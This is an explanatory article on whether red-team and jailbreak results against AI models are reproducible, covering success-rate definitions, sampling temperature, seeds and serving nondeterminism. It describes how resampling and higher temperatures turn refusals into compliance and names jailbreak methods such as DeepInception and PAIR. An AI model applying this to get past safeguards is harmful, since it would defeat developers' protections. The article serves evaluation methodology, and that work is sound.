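# Measuring whether red-team results on AI models are reproducible

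## What it means for a red-team result to be reproducible

Red teaming an AI model or product means deliberately searching for inputs that make it behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it more broadly, as a systematic search by dedicated people for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. In a behavioural red-team test, the tester sends the model some text (a prompt), reads the response, and decides whether the model did something it should have refused, without inspecting the model's internals or retraining it. An elicitation method is a fixed way of prompting the model to draw out such behaviour, and is usually called a jailbreak when its purpose is to get around the model's safeguards. A trial is one complete attempt, from a fresh start to a judged outcome.

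A red-team result is the claim that some elicitation method worked on some model. Testers often report it with an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that counted as successes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as a pillar of modern AI risk assessment, and also notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Roughly, a result is reproducible if it holds when someone tries again, though most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as trying again.

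Suppose a tester types a prompt into a company's chat page, and the model gives an answer it should have withheld. That afternoon she sends the same prompt twice through the company's API, and the model refuses both times. A month later the company releases a new model. She tries the prompt once more and gets another refusal. Colleagues who read her notes could conclude that the chat page is less safe than the API, that the update fixed the problem, or that the first answer was a fluke, but her four trials aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

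### How a single trial works

A red-team result can be a fluke because language models generate text partly at random. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T).

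Suppose that at temperature 1 the odds are 19 to 1 that a reply opens with a refusing word rather than a complying one. At temperature T the odds become 19 to the power 1/T, which is about 40 to 1 at temperature 0.8 and a little over 4 to 1 at temperature 2. The complying opening therefore appears in about 2.5% of replies at temperature 0.8 and 19% at temperature 2. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely draw at the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

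This happens at ordinary settings too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model whose weights anyone can download. They worded the requests plainly, with no jailbreak, and used a temperature of 0.8, their software's documented default. In their main benchmark, these plain requests produced no successes on that model. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, the strictest of the three scoring methods they used on this test counted at least one success for half of the requests. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because some responses were incoherent or unrelated, the team had no accuracy check for that scoring method, and picking the best of many responses can magnify a scorer's mistakes. Still, a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will refuse next time.

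The tester reached the model by two access routes, or paths from tester to model, and so ran two different tests. In the browser she used a finished product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface or content filters. Her program used an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for exchanging requests and responses between pieces of software. Through an API the tester can usually set the temperature herself and write her own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites critics who say that many red-team exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it.

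A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, must then decide whether the response counts as a success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found trained classifiers in 39 of them, language models acting as judges in 35, lists of refusal phrases in 14 and human annotators in 13, with many papers combining several. These judges apply different standards. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news responds with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A list of refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the response contains none of them, but a human reader may well decide that the headline is harmless.

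### One success and a success rate

If the tester's saved answer is genuine and she judged it correctly, it shows that this product could produce such an answer on that day, even if it later refuses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". They largely exempt it from their criticism of the field because its purpose is to find examples and unsuspected problems without trying to quantify them. An example may be enough for a developer who needs to fix a fault.

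A rate is a bigger claim because it uses the trials someone ran to estimate how often the behaviour occurs across all the trials nobody ran. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two jailbreaks that score 0.65 and 0.40 on the same system. The first did better in those trials, but concluding that it is the better jailbreak requires an inference about the quantity behind each number (statisticians call it the estimand), and the inference fails if the two numbers estimate different things. They compare this to medicine, where nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The same mismatch arises in red teaming when one team allows a single try per prompt and another allows several hundred.

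They then state two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful: it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, and the measured rates must be accurate measurements of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues had concluded in an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), that one generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems. The later position is more useful to testers because it specifies what they would have to get right.

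An existence proof shows only that a model complied at least once, so it cannot be used to rank models. Suppose two models each comply with a certain prompt on 5% of trials, and a tester tries the prompt 20 times on each. Each model has a 64% chance of complying at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). In 46% of such comparisons, exactly one model complies at least once, even though both are equally likely to comply. A headline saying that testers "broke" one model but not the other could therefore reflect chance alone.

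Existence proofs and rates call for different kinds of repetition. To check an existence proof, a second person examines the exact prompt, the full response and the identity of the model, and judges whether the response meets the stated criterion. A fresh success strengthens the case, but a short run of failures does little to weaken it, because an attack with a 5% chance of success has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. To check a rate, the second person has to run new trials under the same conditions and see whether the new rate agrees with the old one to within chance variation. The rate may be reproduced even if the individual successes are not, as when ten prompts out of a hundred succeed both times but they are not the same ten.

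### Two words from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for these checks. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines precision as how closely values agree when someone measures the same or similar objects repeatedly under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are made within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. The vocabulary also defines an intermediate case, in which the procedure and location stay the same over a longer period but other conditions, such as the operators or calibration, may change.

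All of these are matters of degree and depend on the list of conditions. JCGM asks that a specification give the conditions that changed and those that did not, as far as is practical. This may be the most useful line in the document for red teaming, because "we reproduced the jailbreak" means very little until the reader knows what was different the second time.

Computing uses the words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under its current definitions, a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with independently developed materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the two words had the opposite meanings until May 2020, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 corresponds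 to a "reproduced" badge from 2021. JCGM's "reproducibility", which involves different measuring systems, is closer to ACM's current "replicated".

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which sets out the older scheme, borrows from metrology by treating a computational experiment as a measurement of a virtual object. Results should agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment but need not be identical, and any differences should leave the paper's main claims standing. This standard is sensible for models that sample their answers, because identical numbers would often be a coincidence.

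In the invented case, the tester could have tested repeatability by sending the prompt again through the same chat page, on the same day, to the same model version and with the same person judging, but never did. Moving to the API changes the measuring system, so whether the browser and API results agree is a question of reproducibility. However, if the chat page has its own filters, they are part of the product under test, and switching to the API changes both the measuring system and the thing being measured.

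The new model fits the vocabulary least well. JCGM's definitions all require the same or similar objects, and the tester is trying to find out whether next month's model is similar to this month's. The new model's refusal does not show that her original result was unreproducible, because that result concerned the old model and only trials on the old model can confirm or undermine it. People do speak of a jailbreak "reproducing" on a new version, which is harmless if they name the version as the condition that changed.

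### Rival explanations for the same record

Five things could explain the tester's one success and three refusals, alone or in combination: chance, the access route, the model version, the judge, and the harness (the code that sends prompts, collects responses and records outcomes).

Chance alone could explain the success and the three refusals that followed. If the prompt succeeds on a quarter of trials whatever the route and version, three straight refusals will follow the first success 42% of the time (0.75³). If it succeeds on half of trials, the figure is 12.5%. The refusals would be surprising only if the prompt nearly always worked; at a 90% success rate, they would occur about 0.1% of the time. The tester cannot tell which of these rates applies. Testers also tend to write up the prompts that worked, and if she had tried thirty prompts once each, the one that succeeded was more likely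 than the others to have been lucky.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this variation by running one automated attack three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random seed, and comparing the lists of harmful behaviours that each run obtained. Agreement averaged 0.62 on the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes that equals 1 when two lists match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Some of the disagreement arose because the attack searched for new prompts on each run. Exact replay, in which the tester sends the identical prompts again, removes that part and leaves the variation from the model's own sampling.

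The same study measured the judge's noise separately by having it grade one set of responses many times. When the researchers split those gradings into two groups, the groups agreed at 0.93 on average, so the judge was a much smaller source of noise than the attack. But this only shows that one judge agreed with itself. Wan and colleagues gave identical responses to eight judges, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. If the tester read the browser answer herself and left the API answers to a script that looks for refusal phrases, she changed judges without noticing. The script would have counted a reply that opens with an apology and then complies as a refusal.

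The route explanation covers every difference between the chat page and her program. The page may run the model at a different temperature, add a system prompt she cannot see, or include earlier messages from the same conversation. It may also use a different version of the model under the same product name.

The new model may simply have better safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists differences between models as one factor that affects whether published attacks reproduce. Some attacks in the benchmark are several years old, and the models in the original papers may have been more susceptible to them than newer ones. The benchmark's documentation adds that attacks tuned to one model or family do not always transfer to others. A refusal from next month's model could therefore mean that it resists harmful requests of this kind in general, or only that this particular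 wording has stopped working while a slightly different one would still work.

Harness faults are the least interesting explanation when results differ between runs, and they are easy to overlook. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tested AI agents on finding security flaws in mobile apps, ran each of 250 configurations twice. Agents triggered a flaw at least once in 77 configurations, but on both attempts in only 47. Scoring was deterministic, so an inconsistent judge can't explain the difference. Most of the discrepancies came from what the agent managed to build on a given attempt, but a minority came from the test pipeline, such as a change in a network setting or a provider's abuse policy that cut off the agent's work. These proportions don't apply to refusals in a chat model, but the same type of fault can occur there, and a harness that records a time-out or an empty response as a refusal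 will make any model look safer than it is.

The tester can't explain her results because she changed several things at once. When she moved from the browser to the API, she changed the route, probably the temperature and possibly the judge, and she ran too few trials at every stage to know how much results vary by chance. Procedures for measuring reproducibility separate these explanations by changing only one condition at a time and running enough trials to measure the variation due to chance. Some of the checks take little effort. She still has the browser answer, so before sending another prompt she could run it through the script that scored the API answers to see whether the two judges agree on it.

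## Choosing which success rate to measure

The tester in the invented case had one prompt and four trials. Suppose she starts again with a hundred prompts and runs ten trials of each, keeping the access route, model version and judge fixed. She could report the share of the thousand trials that succeeded, the share of prompts that succeeded at least once, or the share of prompts that succeeded all ten times. Jailbreak papers use "attack success rate" for more than one of these. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the term ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

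### Three rates from the same trials

A prompt's success probability, p, is the chance that it succeeds on one trial under fixed conditions. The tester cannot observe p directly and has to estimate it from repeated trials. Each of the three rates is the average of some function of p across prompts.

The one-shot rate is the mean of p, which is the chance that a single trial succeeds on a prompt picked at random from the set. The any-of-k rate counts a prompt as a success if at least one of k trials succeeds. A prompt fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the any-of-k rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k. The all-of-k rate requires every trial to succeed and is the mean of p^k. The three rates are identical at k = 1. As k grows, the any-of-k rate never falls and the all-of-k rate never rises.

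Researchers who measure model capabilities call these quantities pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k in a benchmark for tasks such as customer service, where an agent that succeeds only occasionally is of little use. Jailbreak papers have no standard names for these quantities. Some call the any-of-k rate "Top-1", but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the paper introducing the GPTFuzzer attack uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt template.

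All of these formulas assume that the k trials are independent and share the same p. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states this condition for its all-of-k figures. Fresh sessions with unchanged settings should come close to meeting it, but attempts within one conversation do not, nor do attempts by an attacker who reads each refusal and adapts. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, near-duplicate prompts, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks produce different success curves as the number of attempts grows. A tester can still count how many goals an adaptive attacker reached within k attempts, but can't calculate that number from a one-shot rate.

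The simplest way to estimate an any-of-k or all-of-k rate is to run exactly k trials per prompt and count the prompts that qualify. A tester who ran more than k trials can use all of them. For a prompt with c successes in n trials, τ-bench gives C(c, k)/C(n, k) as the all-of-k estimate and 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) as the any-of-k estimate, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With two successes in ten trials, the any-of-5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 67%. This shortcut underestimates the any-of-k rate on average because the formula flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. The corresponding all-of-k formula, p^k, steepens as p rises, so the shortcut overestimates that rate on average.

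### What the average leaves out

Two hypothetical sets each contain a hundred prompts. In set A, every prompt has p = 0.2. In set B, twenty prompts have p = 1 and the other eighty have p = 0.

| Rate | Averaged over prompts | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | p | 20% | 20% |
| Any-of-10 | 1 − (1 − p)^10 | 89% | 20% |
| All-of-10 | p^10 | about 0.00001% | 20% |

If A and B were the same prompts tried on two models, the models would look equally safe by their one-shot rates. But someone who tried each prompt ten times would succeed on nearly 90% of prompts with one model and only 20% with the other, where retrying doesn't help. The first model's developer would need to fix occasional compliance with any prompt, while the second's would need to fix the responses to twenty specific prompts.

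Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the mean rate alone does not show how success probabilities vary across tasks. A tester therefore has to report the distribution of p as well as its average, ideally as a count of successes for every prompt. Even two trials per prompt give a first estimate of its spread, because the all-of-2 rate minus the square of the one-shot rate equals the variance of p across prompts. That variance is 0 for set A (0.04 − 0.04) and 0.16 for set B (0.20 − 0.04), the largest value possible with an average of 20%.

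The distribution also determines how well individual successes repeat. If the tester picks one of her successful trials at random and runs that prompt again, the chance of a second success is the all-of-2 rate divided by the one-shot rate, which is 20% in set A and 100% in set B. Two teams could therefore report the same attack success rate but differ widely in how often their successful jailbreaks work again.

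Real systems can differ in this way. *Bank-World* ran 25 tasks eight times each and counted a run as a success if the agent completed the task. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once (an any-of-8 rate of 76%) but none all eight times (an all-of-8 rate of 0%). An Opus model completed 17 tasks at least once (68%) and six all eight times (24%). Gemini therefore leads on the any-of-8 rate and Opus on the all-of-8 rate, though the any-of-8 gap is only two tasks and may be noise. The all-of-2 rates were closer, at 24% for Gemini and 33% for Opus, so they were a poor guide to the gap after eight attempts.

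The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested three automated methods on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation had a lower one-shot success rate than ADV-LLM but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Each attempt drew a new prompt, a new response and a new verdict, so p here describes a harmful request paired with an attack method, not one fixed wording.

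The prompts with very small p determine how fast the average success rate rises at large k. For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. After ten attempts it is 11% if p = 0.2, but still 99% if p = 0.001. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that when enough prompts have a p close to zero, the gap between the average and 100% shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. They found this pattern in jailbreak data for several models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it had complied with every prompt at least once within the sampling budget, so no prompts had a p low enough to slow the average down.

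Small trials are least informative about prompts with a low chance of success per attempt (p). A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 90% chance of failing all ten of ten attempts, which makes it look the same as a prompt that never works. Feng and colleagues used 100 trials per request to predict the any-of-1,000 rate. When they put each observed rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^1000, the predictions missed by 12 percentage points on average and were usually too low. Fitting a beta distribution to the values of p cut the average error to 1.7 points, but this method depends on p having roughly that distribution, and they checked it on only two target models. Reports should label a rate as an extrapolation if it covers more attempts than anyone ran.

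### What has to match before two rates are comparable

The choice of k only partly defines the success rate being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues define the rest with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion states which responses count as undesirable for a given request. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests the test should represent. The conditions are the attacker's access, resources and constraints, such as whether they can change the temperature or must develop the attack on a different model. An aggregation rule, such as one-shot or any-of-k, then turns the outcomes of individual attempts into a rate.

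A tester has no direct access to the criterion or the distribution, so she uses a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore require both conceptual coherence (comparable estimands) and measurement validity (accurate measurements of those estimands) for a meaningful comparison.

Conceptual coherence can fail even when two success rates use the same aggregation rule. Suppose a model complies with 40% of the prompts on an adult-content list and 20% of those on a crime list. This doesn't show that the model is more vulnerable on adult content, because whoever wrote the lists may have made one easier than the other. If both lists were random samples of what real users ask, the comparison would show how often the model misbehaves on each subject in actual use, rather than how vulnerable it is.

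One example of a failure of validity comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written in 2024 to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy at the time, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a high rate on such prompts is poor evidence of a safety problem. More trials would not have helped because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, repeated attempts reduce uncertainty about the prompts in the set but cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Errors by the judge are the other main threat to validity, particularly when they are more common on one model than on another.

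### A best of 392 against a single sample

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one response per request, whereas Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

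The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, while the 0.31 is the rate of succeeding on a single try. If a request has even a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Greedy Coordinate Gradient had produced 500 successive versions of its attack for each request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that trying 392 of them would have been a fairer test.

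They then tested how much the settings mattered by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the original settings and at two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature because, although p fell for many prompts, it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and a small p is enough when there are 49 chances. Raising the temperature therefore moved the model from something like the invented set B part of the way towards set A. The result is less clear on the smaller 7B model, where the one-shot rate also rose with temperature.

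In the third part of the case study, Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well an attacker would do with no jailbreak. They sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original evaluation, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

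The 83% deserves less weight for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, and say that the two figures are not directly comparable. Temperature 2.0 is far above the usual settings, and some of the prompts were barely harmful. Llama 2 is an old model, so none of these rates is an estimate for a current one. But the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to any model that samples its answers, and the practical recommendation seems right: anyone who reports an any-of-k rate for a jailbreak should also report that rate for the plain requests, with the same k and settings.

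### When the number of attempts changes the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in a newer comparison of eight jailbreak methods. They ran every method on the same 50 requests and three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), but allowed some methods only one response per request and others as many as 25. On Vicuna, a method called rewriting, with up to 25 responses, succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, with one response, succeeded on 32%. When they allowed both methods up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% of requests and rewriting on 16%.

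They do not claim statistical significance for any of these differences, and they did not repeat the complete experiment to see how much the results vary. Chance in the responses alone would be unlikely to produce gaps of 32 and 50 percentage points on 50 requests. The cause of the reversal is harder to identify, because cutting rewriting from 25 responses to five also cut it from five separate searches to one, so it lost starting points as well as attempts. Even at five responses each, rewriting takes more work, because it also calls the model to revise prompts and check for refusals.

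DeepInception's figures provide a check on the formulas. If every request had p = 0.32, the any-of-5 rate would be 1 − 0.68^5, or 85%. The observed rate was 66%, as would be expected if the method works often on some requests and hardly ever on others. However, a one-shot rate from 50 single trials is a rough estimate, and a true rate of 20% on every request would predict an any-of-5 rate of 67%.

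An any-of-k rate reveals little about p, as the same team's result for plain requests on Llama 2-7B shows. By the strictest scoring method, half of the 50 requests succeeded at least once in 100 tries. (The other two methods gave 80% and 100%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.) The one-shot rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if each of the 25 successful requests succeeded only once, to 50%, if they succeeded every time. The main benchmark suggests that the rate is near the bottom of this range, since single responses to the same requests produced no successes there. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would distinguish a model that rarely complies on any one try from a model that refuses however often someone asks.

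Extra attempts can use different prompts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an attack called PAIR on Mistral-7B with three prompt templates, which succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 requests. At least one of the three succeeded on 88%. They argue that papers usually report only the best configuration, and should add the average over all configurations and the share of requests on which any of them succeeded. This is sensible, but the 88% figure is not enough to support their explanation that different templates work on different requests, because using three templates also means trying three times. If all requests were equally easy, at least one of three independent tries with those success rates would succeed on 93% of them by chance alone. Running the best template three times would have shown how much of the gain came from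 using different templates and how much came from trying again.

### Matching the rate to the question

A persistent attacker needs only one success, so the any-of-k rate is the right one for estimating what they could obtain. The rate can't be interpreted without k, which should reflect how many attempts the attacker could make. Someone who has downloaded a model can sample from it thousands of times, while someone using a service that suspends accounts after a few flagged requests cannot. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the evaluation and reporting the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. It also recommends stating what happens after an early success. Stopping there does not affect an any-of-k count, but it leaves too few trials to calculate the other rates.

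The one-shot rate is the relevant measure for an ordinary user who asks once and reads the answer, if it is measured at the product's own settings and on requests like those users really send. It is also the right rate for estimating total exposure. If the one-shot rate is 0.1% and users send a million such requests, the expected number of bad responses is 1,000, whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few prompts. This rate takes the least effort to measure, and testers tend to put little effort into measuring it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises work on AI agents for reporting only the one-shot rate, too often from a single run.

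A claim that a method works reliably should be supported by the all-of-k rate, not the any-of-k rate. Set A has an any-of-10 rate of 89%, but practically no prompt in it would work ten times in a row. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, reports the two rates as upper and lower bounds on performance and interprets a large gap between them as a sign that a model can sometimes do a task but not consistently. Likewise, a jailbreak method with a high any-of-10 rate and an all-of-10 rate near zero works eventually, but anyone trying to reproduce one of its successes should expect several failures first.

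Readers also have to check whether a rate counts the attacker's successes or the agent's. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, reports the share of attempts in which the attack succeeded and adds an all-of-k rate to describe the agent's reliability. If a success in that second rate means that the agent resisted, the formula becomes the mean of (1 − p)^k, where p is still the attacker's chance. This equals 100% minus the attacker's any-of-k rate. An agent that resists 99% of single attempts on every task would therefore resist all of 100 attempts on only 37% of tasks.

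A tester who isn't sure which question her readers will ask can run the same number of trials on every prompt and save each outcome. She can then calculate all three rates for any k up to that number. Published results are rarely detailed enough for this. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because earlier researchers hadn't logged enough detail for a reanalysis.

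## Repeating the same attack and deciding how many trials to run

All three success rates depend on p, which a tester can estimate only by repeating the same trial. Two trials of one prompt may end differently because the model samples tokens at random, the server's arithmetic varies slightly, the earlier conversation differs, or an automated attacker has rewritten the prompt. Repeats measure the effect of whatever the tester lets vary, so she has to decide before starting what to hold fixed.

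### Temperature and seeds

Software draws tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting value called the seed into a fixed sequence of numbers. With the same seed, prompt, settings and arithmetic, a model produces the same text. Changing the seed draws a new sample from the model's possible outputs.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's refusal changes when the same request is sampled again. He sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five seeds at each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the flip rate, the share of requests that did not get the same label on all five seeds.

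| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged partial answers with full compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he merged them with refusals, it fell to 11.4%. Flip rates also rise with the number of runs. A request that a model refuses 90% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one different outcome in five runs and an 88% chance in 20, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

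Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. The unstable requests were mostly ones where it is debatable whether the model should refuse. They included 89% of the copyright-related requests, 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. A list with many copyright requests will therefore make a model look erratic.

Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per request, depending on the temperature. He based this on how often a small sample gives the same majority label as the full set. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly high because the single response was itself one of the five. His recommendation suits a benchmark that gives each request one verdict, but a red-teamer usually wants to know p, the attack's success rate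 per trial. A prompt that succeeds on 30% of trials has "refusal" as its majority label, and more samples only make that label more certain.

Reusing the same seed can also make repeated trials misleading. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to its documentation page *Reproducibility*, the seed defaults to 0 and results stay consistent from one run to the next, even above temperature 0. Testers who restart the program and rerun the same script could collect near-copies of their first answers and mistake them for a successful replication. They should give each trial its own seed and record it.

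Testers can't set the temperature on some commercial models. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting and that the setting will be ignored. A harness that requests temperature 0 may therefore get ordinary sampling without any error. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Testers can't turn off the randomness in such models, so they have to measure it.

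### Differences that remain at temperature 0

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the replies should match. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the differences to the order in which processors add numbers.

A model's token scores come from very long sums. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of the tester's token scores. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change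 which one ranks first, and the model then continues the text from a different token.

In ordinary text generation, the routines give identical results whenever the whole batch is identical. The tester sees variation only because she doesn't control the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejected a more common explanation for the variation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

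The lab requested 1,000 replies to one question from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

These differences can affect test scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. The effect on refusals appears to be much smaller. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) varied the batch size at temperature 0 on three small models. An automated screen found that the label changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts. A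 reviewer then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In many of the others, the scoring software had misclassified a reworded refusal. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a larger set of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, but those figures come from automated scoring without the same correction.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases whose labels had already changed once. On the standard version of vLLM, 22 changed label again, and with the batch-invariant routines none did. This is good evidence for the mechanism on that software and hardware. It doesn't show how often ordinary prompts change label, because he had picked the 55 for being unstable.

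Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0, between 5% and 12%, look far higher, but he counted any disagreement among five runs, used three labels, and relied on an automated judge that sometimes labeled identical text differently. He also compared the raw responses directly, without the judge. Llama's five replies were identical, character for character, for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%. So the wording often changes at temperature 0, but a real change from refusal to compliance is probably rare. Both studies used small open models, so we can't tell from them how large commercial models behave.

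A tester who runs the model herself can remove most of this variation. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar one for SGLang, another program of this kind. The mode is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with an improved version of the batch-invariant code. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still lists the feature as a beta, and reproducible results are guaranteed only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Results can also depend on how many processors share the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this problem with another set of routines. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,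 report that numerical precision also affects results and argue that evaluators often neglect it. A tester who uses a company's API can't control any of these factors.

Even perfect determinism wouldn't replace repeated trials. In the earlier example, the model had a 19 in 20 chance of starting with a refusing word at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it refuses every time, so the test misses the one-in-twenty compliance that real users would see. Deterministic runs are useful for finding faults in the harness, but to estimate how often an attack succeeds against a product, the tester has to sample at the settings the product uses.

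### Conversation state

A model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far. If a tester sends the same prompt again after a refusal, the model's input now includes that refusal. The second attempt is therefore not a repeat of the first, and it may be more or less likely to succeed.

Each trial therefore needs a new conversation. In a consumer product that may not be enough, because memory features, saved preferences and account restrictions can carry over from earlier sessions. A new API request usually contains only what the harness puts in it, but a harness that keeps appending to one list of messages accidentally carries earlier trials into later ones. The tester can check for this by logging and comparing the complete requests for the first and last trials.

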